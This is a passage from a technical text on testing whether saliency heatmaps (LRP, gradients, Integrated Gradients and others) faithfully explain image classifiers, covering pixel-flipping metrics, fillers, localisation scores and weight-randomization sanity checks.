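People tend to trust a heatmap when it highlights the parts of a picture that they would have looked at themselves. Such a heatmap is plausible, but it is faithful only if the model's output depends on those parts. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with a handwritten 3. A heatmap that covers the whole digit looks sensible, but it doesn't explain why the network classified the image as a 3 rather than an 8 or 9. A more useful heatmap marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes.

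A faithful heatmap can also look wrong. For example, if a classifier has learned nothing, its heatmaps should look random. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "causal validity", which an explanation has if changing the highlighted tissue changes the prediction, from "causability", which it has if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. A heatmap that highlights the edge of the slide has low causability, but it reveals a fault in the model if the model does rely on the edge.

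Plausibility needs human judges, whereas faithfulness can be tested on the model itself, by changing the input and observing the output.

### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues had proposed pixel flipping for black-and-white digits, where a pixel can literally be flipped. Samek and colleagues extended it to regions of colour photographs:

1. Compute the heatmap once and give each region of the image a relevance score.
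2. Sort the regions from most to least relevant.
3. Replace the first region with a filler, such as grey, a blur or random noise, and record the output.
4. Replace the next region as well, and continue down the list.

The faster the output falls, the better the heatmap has identified what the output depended on. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall over all steps:

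$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. A larger AOPC is better. Some papers, such as *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), instead report the area under the curve, for which smaller is better.

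The following numbers are invented. A picture has four regions, a to d, and a logit of 10:

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Average output | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 10, 4, 3, 1, 0 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| b, a, c, d | 10, 8, 3, 1, 0 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| d, c, b, a | 10, 10, 9, 6, 0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

In the first row, the output has fallen by 0, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which averages 6.4. A heatmap that ranks region a first therefore scores better than one that ranks b first. The last row shows the regions of the first heatmap removed from least to most relevant. With a good heatmap, the output should then stay high for as long as possible.

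Many papers report deletion and insertion curves. Deletion is another name for pixel flipping. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler and restores the most relevant regions first, so the output rises quickly if the heatmap is good. In the example, restoring a, b, c and d in turn gives outputs of 0, 6, 9, 10 and 10, which is the last row read backwards. With the same filler, an insertion curve therefore contains the same information as the curve from removing the least relevant regions first.

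Pixel flipping uses only the order of the scores. The example network from the earlier sections, $f = 2\max(0, 3x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, outputs 5 at $(1, 2)$. LRP-0 gives scores of 7 and −2, and the z⁺ rule gives 3 and 2. Both rank $x_1$ first, so both produce the curve 5, 2, 0 when the filler is zero, even though $x_2$ counts as lowering the output under LRP-0 and raising it under the z⁺ rule. The $z^B$ rule gives scores of 2.2 and 2.8, so $x_2$ is removed first. The curve is then 5, 7, 0, and the AOPC is 1, compared with about 2.67 for the other two rules.

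Another test compares the scores with the leave-one-out scores, usually by correlation. This takes the size of each score into account, but it is misleading when several features carry the same evidence, like the pixels in the centre of Ancona and colleagues' handwritten zero. A heatmap that correctly marks all of them agrees poorly with the leave-one-out scores.

Faithfulness correlation reduces the problem by removing random groups of features and correlating each group's summed relevance with the resulting fall in the output. Ancona and colleagues had used a version with groups of equal size. The example network has only three groups, and removing $x_1$, $x_2$ or both lowers the output by 3, −2 and 5. The correlation is 0.88 for LRP-0, 0.91 for the z⁺ rule and 0.56 for the $z^B$ rule. The z⁺ rule scores slightly higher than LRP-0 even though its relevance for $x_2$ has the wrong sign,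 because correlation depends only on how closely summed relevance and the change in output vary together.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* recommends comparing pixel-flipping results with those from a random order and from the best order that a brute-force search can find. The best order could itself serve as an explanation, but finding it usually takes far too long.

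### The comparison of 2015

Samek and colleagues used this procedure to compare LRP with two older kinds of heatmap. Sensitivity maps show the size of the gradient at each pixel but not its sign. Deconvolution runs the network's filters in reverse and discards negative signals on the way back to the input. It uses no information about how the network processed the particular image except the positions of the maxima in pooling layers.

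The test used 5,040 images from each of three collections, SUN397, ILSVRC2012 (the ImageNet challenge) and MIT Places. In each image, it replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the area, with random values. The process was repeated ten times to even out the effect of the random values. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1. Samek and colleagues took these settings from the original LRP paper without optimising them, which makes the result more convincing. They plotted the AOPC curves, but their only table of results lists heatmap file sizes, as a measure of noise. On ImageNet, a heatmap saved as a JPEG took 13 kB for LRP, 18 kB for deconvolution and 22 kB for sensitivity. Smaller files indicate simpler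 heatmaps, which can still be wrong.

The study matters historically mainly because it replaced judgement by eye with a numerical measure. The two methods it compared with LRP were weak by later standards, since neither was designed to divide the output among the inputs. On SUN397, sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to unreliable gradients, because the classifier had been trained on MIT Places and the SUN397 pictures were unlike its training data.

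They also measured AOPC while training a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that it rose with the network's accuracy. AOPC therefore depends on the network as well as the heatmap, so a higher value for one network than for another doesn't show that the first network's explanation is more faithful.

The ranking of methods can also depend on how many pixels the test removes, because their curves can cross. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues ran pixel flipping on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using a simple inpainting algorithm to fill each gap from its surroundings. Integrated Gradients made the output fall by far the fastest at first, but its curve then flattened.

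### Pictures with holes in them

The main objection to pixel flipping is that a photograph with a hundred squares of noise is unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because the evidence has been removed or because the network reacts unpredictably to noise. If the squares are filled with a plain colour instead, they can count as evidence for another class, such as "checkerboard". Innani and colleagues note that a blacked-out patch in a pathology image isn't tissue.

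Removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves many small holes in the image if those pixels are scattered, but a single gap if they are close together. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) identifies these isolated pixels as a second cause of the fall in the output, alongside the loss of information. A noisy heatmap can therefore do well on this test simply because removing its top pixels damages the image more.

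In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each attribution method, they replace the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with a filler, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images containing the filler, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels were informative.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, since comparing ten methods at five levels of removal requires 50 trainings, even before repeats. It also means testing a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose the original network recognises boats by their hulls and ignores the water. A faithful heatmap marks the hulls, but once they are removed, the new network can learn to use the water instead. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so ROAR gives the faithful heatmap a poor score. ROAR measures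 whether the marked pixels held information that the rest of the image lacked, which is useful to know about a dataset but is not the same as faithfulness to one model.

One can instead train a single network on images with missing patches from the start, which takes less computation. Some networks have nearly learned to handle missing patches already. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two versions of ResNet-50 that were trained differently. The version trained with more elaborate changes to its images still recognised the class confidently when a constant colour had replaced much of the picture, while the standard version did not. So a filler that looks unnatural to people may confuse one network but not another.

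Another answer is to use a better filler. Blücher and colleagues tested five:

- the average colour of the dataset
- patches from a random training image
- a colour from the same picture
- classical inpainting
- a diffusion model, which generates realistic content to fit the surroundings

In one test, researchers removed random regions of images, filled the gaps in different ways, and measured how much probability the network still gave to the original class. Filling the gaps with a diffusion model preserved the most. Patches from other training images did badly, even though they came from real photographs, because they gave the network contradictory evidence. The choice of filler mattered most, with a spread of 0.188 in the measured probability, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

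Diffusion models are slow, however, and a realistic filler can hide the effect of removing a region. If it restores a dog's missing ear because the rest of the dog is still visible, removing the ear has no effect, even if the network relied on it. The outline of a removed region can also reveal what was there, for example when the hole is shaped like a dog.

### When the ranking depends on the filler

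These choices would be a technical detail if every filler gave the same ranking of methods. Blücher and colleagues show that they don't. Each column of this table is a valid pixel flipping test of the same three methods:

| Rank | Training patches, most relevant first | Training patches, least relevant first | Diffusion, most relevant first | Diffusion, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
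| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Sensitivity | Sensitivity | LRP |
| 3 | Sensitivity | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Sensitivity |

They combined five fillers, four region sizes and two networks into 40 setups, and used each to rank the methods on 100 ImageNet pictures. The setups produced 17 different rankings when they removed the most relevant regions first, and 23 when they removed the least relevant first. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, from the University of Tübingen, also describes conflicting rankings as a known problem of such tests.

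Blücher and colleagues trace much of the conflict to the model's output when regions are removed at random. Suppose a gentle filler keeps the average probability of the class at 0.9 under random removal. If a good heatmap sets the order instead, removing the most relevant regions first can lower this average by up to 0.9, but removing the least relevant first can raise it by at most 0.1. With a harsh filler and an average of 0.1, these limits are reversed. In both cases, one of the two removal orders can show only a small difference between good and bad heatmaps.

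Their solution, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), takes the average output when the least relevant regions are removed first and subtracts the average output when the most relevant are removed first. In the invented example above, this gives 7.0 − 3.6 = 3.4. A random order scores zero on average, whatever the filler. Across the 40 setups, SRG produced only 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided measures.

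The only extra computation is a second curve for each image, and a fast filler is good enough. But agreement between setups shows only that the measure is stable. The rankings could agree and still be misleading if every filler is a poor substitute for missing information in the network's input.

With classical inpainting, 25 regions per picture and the standard ResNet-50, the scores were as follows:

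| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same filler as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average colour as filler | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| PredDiff, which removes one region at a time | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 |

LRP did best among the methods that don't remove anything, and it needed only one backward pass. Shapley values did better than LRP, partly because they average the effects of removals, which is close to what the test measures. They stayed ahead of LRP even with a different filler.

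In a ReLU network such as this one, gradient × input (the last row) equals LRP-0, so 0.05 is also roughly what LRP would have scored under its simplest rule. The gap between two LRP rules can be larger than the gap between LRP and any other method in the table. Yet the paper's main text names only the software used for its LRP heatmaps, Zennit, and not the composite. Part of the low score for gradient × input may come from averaging signed values within large regions, where they cancel. With absolute values, its score rose to 0.19.

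### Tests with a known answer

Removal tests are unnecessary when the correct heatmap is known, as it can be for artificial tasks like the tiles with polygons that Bach and colleagues used.

CLEVR-XAI does this with 10,000 computer-generated pictures of simple objects and a network that answers questions about them. About 40,000 simple questions concern a property of a single object, and about 100,000 complex ones involve relations between several. Each question comes with masks of the objects that one needs to answer it. If the network answers well, its relevance should lie on those objects. There are two scores:

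$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}} \qquad \mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|P_{\text{top-}K} \cap GT|}{|GT|}$$

Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of all relevance that falls inside the mask $GT$. Relevance rank accuracy (RRA) is the fraction of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels, $P_{\text{top-}K}$, that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. If the mask covers 100 pixels and 70 of the 100 highest-scoring pixels are in it, RRA is 0.7.

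This test doesn't alter the images, so the main objection to pixel flipping doesn't apply. But it assumes that the network used the objects in the mask, which are the ones needed to answer the question. That assumption is much safer here than for photographs, because the other objects in the scene have random properties and reveal little about the answer.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, check the network as well. Their dataset consists of artificial birds whose parts can be left out, so a bird without its beak is rendered anew, with no hole in the image. One can then compare the change in the output with the relevance of the beak. This is leave-one-out again, but with clean images and parts that mean something to people. Both datasets lack realism, however. A method that works on plain objects or cartoon-like birds may do worse on photographs, where the evidence overlaps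 and the networks are deeper.

### Localisation scores

For photographs, the nearest thing to a known answer is a hand-drawn box around the object. A localisation score measures how much relevance falls inside the box. It takes little computation and needs no replacement values for removed pixels, but it is higher for heatmaps that look right, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

If a boat classifier relies mostly on water, a faithful heatmap might place 80% of its relevance on the water and 20% on the boat, giving a localisation score of 0.2. A program that colours in the boat without using the classifier scores 1. The heatmap that would reveal the problem therefore gets the lower score. For Clever Hans predictors, which get the right answer from an irrelevant feature such as a copyright tag, a low localisation score can be a sign that the method works.

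Kohlbrenner and colleagues recognised this difficulty when they used localisation to compare LRP rules, so they tested whether their networks relied on the objects. They replaced the pixels either inside or outside the box with average values. On both datasets, covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the same amount of background, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption on average, but it doesn't show that the object mattered most in each picture, or what share of the relevance it should have received. The test also depends on the filler used.

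Large boxes also make the test easy. On the ImageNet pictures, giving every pixel the same score already places 0.547 of the relevance inside the box. Pahde and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* that most ImageNet objects are near the centre, so a method that always highlights the centre would do well.

### How much does the composite matter?

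Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether composites were better than a single rule, a question people had until then judged mainly by eye. Their composites used LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. They used about 10,000 Pascal VOC pictures for CaffeNet and the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures for VGG-16. The weighted score multiplies the share of positive relevance inside the box around the object by the ratio of the picture's size to the box's size, which gives more importance to small objects.

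| Rules | VOC: share inside | VOC: weighted | ImageNet: share inside | ImageNet: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α = 2, flat rule at the input | 0.532 | 2.72 | 0.714 | 1.90 |
| Composite with α = 2 | 0.504 | 2.48 | 0.693 | 1.80 |
| Composite with α = 1 | 0.539 | 2.66 | 0.690 | 1.70 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2 throughout | 0.452 | 1.84 | 0.706 | 1.70 |
| z⁺ rule throughout | 0.403 | 1.49 | 0.699 | 1.61 |
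| LRP-0 throughout | 0.480 | 2.13 | 0.632 | 1.35 |
| Same score for every pixel | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 | 1.00 |

The VOC results support the paper's conclusion that composites clearly and consistently outperform the other methods. On ImageNet, composites also do better by the weighted score, though in one case by a tiny margin. By the plain share, however, LRP-αβ with α = 2 throughout and guided backpropagation (0.710), a gradient method, both beat every composite except the one in the first row.

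VOC pictures often contain objects of several classes, and the z⁺ rule used throughout tends to mark all of them. This matters little in a dataset with only one labelled object per picture. LRP-0 does fairly well on CaffeNet but comes last on the deeper VGG-16, as expected from its noisy gradients.

Pahde and colleagues looked at more properties than localisation. They used Quantus, a software toolkit that collects measures of explanation quality, and tested faithfulness (AOPC with blurring), localisation, robustness to small changes in the input, complexity, and how much the heatmap changes when one explains a different class. The images came from 50 ImageNet classes. After canonization, which merges batch normalization into neighbouring layers, faithfulness and RMA were as follows:

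| Network | Faithfulness: z⁺ throughout | Faithfulness: LRP-αβ, α = 2 | Faithfulness: ε and z⁺ composite | RMA: z⁺ throughout | RMA: LRP-αβ, α = 2 | RMA: ε and z⁺ composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

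No setting was best on every network. LRP-αβ was the best or joint best on three networks but the least faithful on EfficientNet. Canonization usually increased faithfulness, for example from 0.15 to 0.31 for the z⁺ rule on DenseNet, but it lowered the faithfulness of LRP-αβ on EfficientNet from 0.29 to 0.20.

They also reran CLEVR-XAI and found that localisation can improve with little change in faithfulness. Using the $z^B$ rule instead of the z⁺ rule at the input layer raised RMA, the localisation score, from 0.70 to 0.83 on simple questions, but faithfulness only rose from 0.51 to 0.52. The localisation scores alone would therefore have exaggerated how much better one heatmap described the model than the other.

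### Choosing the rule by the score

Pahde and colleagues searched for the best settings of LRP-γ on VGG-13. They divided the network into four groups of layers and tried six values of γ in each, with and without canonization, which gave 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations. The best configuration for faithfulness was not the best for localisation or complexity, and the configurations that were best on each measure produced different heatmaps of the same picture. High values of γ in the lowest layers worked well for all three measures. Robustness depended mainly on γ in the lowest layers, while γ in the fully connected layers had the largest effect on how the heatmap changed with the class.

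Such a search is a legitimate way to choose a rule, but the winning score is not a fair estimate of the rule's quality. The best of 2,592 configurations will score well partly by chance and partly because it suits the particular filler and region size. It is also unfair to compare this score with that of Integrated Gradients at its default setting. For a sound comparison, one would choose γ on one set of images, report results on another, include a measure that was not used to choose γ, and tune every method to a similar extent.

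Test settings can also be chosen to favor a particular method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) treats this as an attack on the evaluation and shows that seemingly innocent changes to a measure's parameters can greatly alter the results for several methods and datasets. It proposes ranking methods across many parameter settings instead of one. Blücher and colleagues similarly note that someone could promote almost any method by reporting only the one of their 40 setups in which it does best.

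This is also why LRP has no single rank today. In the 2024 comparison by Blücher and colleagues, LRP with an unnamed composite came first among methods that need no removals. Gibaru and Nyiri's 2026 test does not rank LRP against other methods, because it compared LRP rules only with each other and with random scores. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) applied ten measures to LRP, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) on three collections of satellite and aerial images. They did so because most methods and measures had been developed for ordinary photographs and might not suit such images. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

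Another reason for caution is that researchers from Fraunhofer HHI and the Technische Universität Berlin, where LRP originated, wrote or co-wrote most of the favourable comparisons above, including those by Samek, Kohlbrenner, Pahde, Blücher and their colleagues. They published their setups in detail, and Blücher and colleagues reported that Shapley values did better than LRP. Even so, a user with a new network learns more from running pixel flipping on it in both directions, with two or three fillers and a random order for comparison, than from LRP's rank in a published table.

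## Do the scores depend on the whole network and on the class?

Pixel flipping tests a heatmap by altering the image. Another test keeps the image the same but destroys what the network has learned. A heatmap that explains the network's decision should then change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that some popular heatmaps hardly change. Two years later, Sixt and colleagues reported the same problem for most of the LRP rules they tested and traced it to the arithmetic of the rules.

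### Replacing the weights from the top down

The best-known version of the test is cascading randomization. It replaces the top layer's learned weights with random numbers, recomputes the heatmap, and then does the same for each layer below in turn until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized single layers while leaving the others as trained. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

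They applied these tests to small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), and the weight tests also to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomized in 17 stages. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical in the early layers. In their own run, guided backpropagation also gave the same map after they randomized the last layer.

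Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient × input, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network, though they did not test LRP under that name. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the maps of absolute values stayed similar, and a bird was still recognizable after several stages. This happens because the method multiplies by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still shows the image, especially if its background is zero. A plot of absolute LRP-0 scores may therefore mostly show the input image.

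### The tests of 2020

Sixt and colleagues examined methods that pass something other than the plain gradient down through the network. They included LRP-αβ with three settings, deep Taylor decomposition, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. They also included Excitation Backprop, which uses the z⁺ rule, RectGrad, which discards the smallest gradient values, and PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate from data what part of a neuron's input is signal. The networks were a six-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the test set had 200 images. There were three tests:

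- *Random class.* Explain the correct class and a randomly chosen one, and compare the two maps. The measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.
- *Random weights.* Randomize the network from the top down, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and compare the maps by SSIM.
- *Random relevance.* Leave the weights alone, but put two random sets of relevance scores into an upper layer and pass both down. The cosine similarity between the results is 1 if they point in the same direction, so that they differ at most in overall size.

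In one group of methods, the maps for the correct and the random class had an SSIM very close to 1, and they stayed almost the same even when some convolutional layers were random. In the other group, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. Random relevance converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 under every method except DeepLIFT and LRP-0, though more weakly on VGG-16 for LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4. Sixt and colleagues count LRP-0 among the gradient methods, so their criticism doesn't apply to it.

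For example, they used the z⁺ rule on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same picture, and scaled both maps to lie between 0 and 1. The L1 norm of the difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371.

The CLEVR-XAI study suggested that such a loss might dominate only in networks with very many layers. The six-layer network is evidence against this, because its median cosine similarity under the z⁺ rule exceeded 0.999999.

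### Why the maps become alike

Under the z⁺ rule, the shares into which a neuron divides its relevance are never negative and add up to 1. The shares for a whole layer form a matrix with one column per upper neuron, and passing relevance down means multiplying by this matrix. Take two upper neurons, of which the first sends 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second, while the other sends 40% and 60%:

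$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a network has several such layers, two opposite starting points soon give nearly the same result:

| Layers passed | Start (1, 0) | Start (0, 1) | Difference per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

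Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so after five layers it is 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. Both rows of numbers approach (4/7, 3/7), as would any other starting point with a total of 1. A matrix that sends every starting point in the same direction has rank one. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one under mild conditions. The matrices must settle towards a limit, and this limit must not have a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Columns at right angles would belong to upper neurons with no lower neuron in common. In the proof, each layer only forms mixtures of the columns before it. A mixture lies between its ingredients, so the range of possible directions narrows with every layer.

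This makes the maps for "cat" and "dog" alike. Each explanation starts with all relevance on the output neuron for its class. The matrices for the layers below depend on the image and the weights but not on the class, so both starting points pass through the same product and give nearly the same pattern. If the logits are 12 and 8, one map has larger scores than the other, but Sixt and Landgraf point out that the usual rescaling for display removes this difference. Randomizing the last layer also changes little more than the starting point. If it turns the logit negative, the same picture appears with its colours reversed, which is why Sixt and colleagues also compared each map with its inverse.

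Convergence is fastest in fully connected layers, where every neuron sends relevance to every neuron below. In a convolutional layer, each neuron sends relevance only to a small patch, so relevance from different areas of the image takes longer to mix.

Negative shares can prevent the convergence. In the example network from the earlier sections, LRP-0 divides the relevance of $h_1$ into shares of 3 and −2, and that of $h_2$ into 1/3 and 2/3. The factor is 3 − 1/3 ≈ 2.67, so the layer enlarges the difference between two starting points, and five such layers would enlarge it about 135 times. Under the z⁺ rule, the shares of $h_1$ are 1 and 0, and the same layer shrinks the difference by a third. The averaging that makes z⁺ heatmaps smooth also removes the information about the class, so it is hard to get a map that is both smooth and class-specific.

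A few negative shares are not enough to prevent convergence. LRP-αβ still converged with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4 it converged less on VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisy. DeepLIFT avoids convergence because positive and negative contributions affect each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two, DeepLIFT converged as well.

### Contrastive LRP and composites

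Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already noticed this effect in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They used the $z^B$ rule in the lowest layer and the z⁺ rule above it on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each picture, they made maps for the three most likely classes and ten others chosen at random, and the maps were almost identical. On pictures with a zebra and an elephant, the map for either class highlighted both animals.

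They blamed the pattern of active ReLUs and the positions of the maxima in pooling layers, which determine where relevance can flow and are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and the evidence supports them. Gradient × input uses the same ReLUs and maxima, but its scores do change with the class.

Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues proposed as a remedy, subtracts a second map that stands for "anything but a zebra":

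$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0, \; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

One version of $R_{\text{dual}}$ spreads the zebra logit evenly over all other classes and passes it backwards from there. Another starts from the zebra neuron but reverses the sign of its weights. Either version starts with the same total as the original zebra map, so it can be subtracted from that map without rescaling. On VGG-16, the resulting map for "zebra" marked only the zebra.

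In the two-neuron example, the difference between the maps after five layers is (0.0024, −0.0024), and taking the maximum with zero leaves (0.0024, 0). Scaled for display, this gives a heatmap with one bright input and one blank one, although the two maps shared 99.8% of their relevance. Subtraction makes the remaining information about the class visible but cannot restore what the layers have averaged away, and Sixt and colleagues also find that the underlying problem remains. The scores can also no longer be read as shares of the logit, because the two maps have equal totals and their difference adds up to zero before the maximum removes the negative half. A contrastive score means that a pixel counts more for this class than for the alternatives.

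This limited information is still useful. Gu and colleagues replaced a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around the highest-scoring point with average values, using the ImageNet validation images, and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
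| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The contrastive versions did clearly better than LRP on AlexNet and slightly better on VGG-16. They also placed their strongest scores inside the box around the object more often than LRP did. The same method can compare hidden neurons. For a picture of a toyshop, LRP gave almost the same map for eight neurons in a fully connected layer of VGG-16, while the contrastive maps highlighted a lion for one neuron, a gorilla for another and a monkey for a third.

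Composites are the other common remedy, because they can preserve negative relevance in the fully connected layers, where convergence would be fastest. Sixt and colleagues tested composites with LRP-0 at the top and LRP-αβ below. On VGG-16, random weights did change the maps, but mostly by making some areas stronger and others weaker. The structure within each area hardly changed, because the convolutional layers still converged. Such a composite can dim the elephant when explaining "zebra", but the fine detail on the zebra is a poor guide to which of its features favoured "zebra" over other classes. Composites did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, because this network averages over all positions just before its only fully connected layer, which makes the gradient from the top the same everywhere in the image.

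### How much should a heatmap change?

Guided backpropagation had the best score on VGG-16 in the table above, although it is the method that most clearly fails the randomization test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of LRP's inventors, started from this kind of discrepancy in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They computed heatmaps for 1,000 ImageNet pictures on three networks and replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this test, but the order was roughly reversed under randomization.

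Part of their explanation concerns SSIM. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps vary independently, the covariance is zero and so, nearly, is the whole expression. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would therefore pass with one of the best possible scores. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which helps them in this test for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

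The other part is that a network with random upper layers still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't react to it, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful heatmap leaves the lake blank in both cases. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. A theorem in the paper shows that if two groups of neurons are the same size and the activations in one are at least ten times as large as in the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights.

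In ResNets, heatmaps can also stay the same because shortcuts carry signals around a randomized layer. Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits still correlated with the original ones and the LRP map barely changed. When they split the map by path, the part that came through the random layer had changed a great deal, but the larger part that came through the shortcut had not, so the nearly unchanged heatmap was correct.

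They conclude that randomizing the weights can show whether a heatmap depends on them at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass the test. They also suggest comparing heatmaps only where the network responds to the input, and leaving out whatever passes through shortcuts, though they admit that neither is easy to define for networks in general.

This is a convincing argument against using SSIM to rank methods, but a weaker defence of the z⁺ rule, because two of the three tests by Sixt and colleagues leave every weight unchanged. If the map stays the same when the class being explained changes from "zebra" to "elephant", it cannot show why the network gave a particular class its score.

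Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a different objection. An MNIST picture contains a digit and nothing else, so a trained and a random network may both yield a map of the digit, and for the trained network this would be right. The similarity then comes from the task and not from the method. They designed tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what a random network would produce:

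- deciding whether the lower half of a digit is missing
- naming either the digit in a picture or a shape added to it, with a separate network for each
- classifying pairs of small photographs in which only one of the two determines the label

Guided backpropagation now passed the test. Its maps for the trained networks differed visibly from its maps for random ones and marked the right object. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods. However, they tested only guided backpropagation and the gradient, not LRP. In the photograph task, the label never depended on the second picture, so even the lower layers may have learned to suppress it. The map could then omit this picture even if the method could not separate two classes that the same network recognises.

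Later uses of the test have not settled the question. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results of DeepLIFT and the methods that leave gradients unmodified change when the weights are randomized. Binder and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that a method's result can vary greatly with the model and the task. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the original top-down version of the test to a new kind of image classifier. The maps from before and after randomization were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

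LRP users can avoid most of these complications by also computing a heatmap for the runner-up class, which takes one more backward pass. If the two heatmaps match, they may still show what the network responded to in the picture, but they don't explain why one class scored higher than the other.

### Changing the map without changing the prediction

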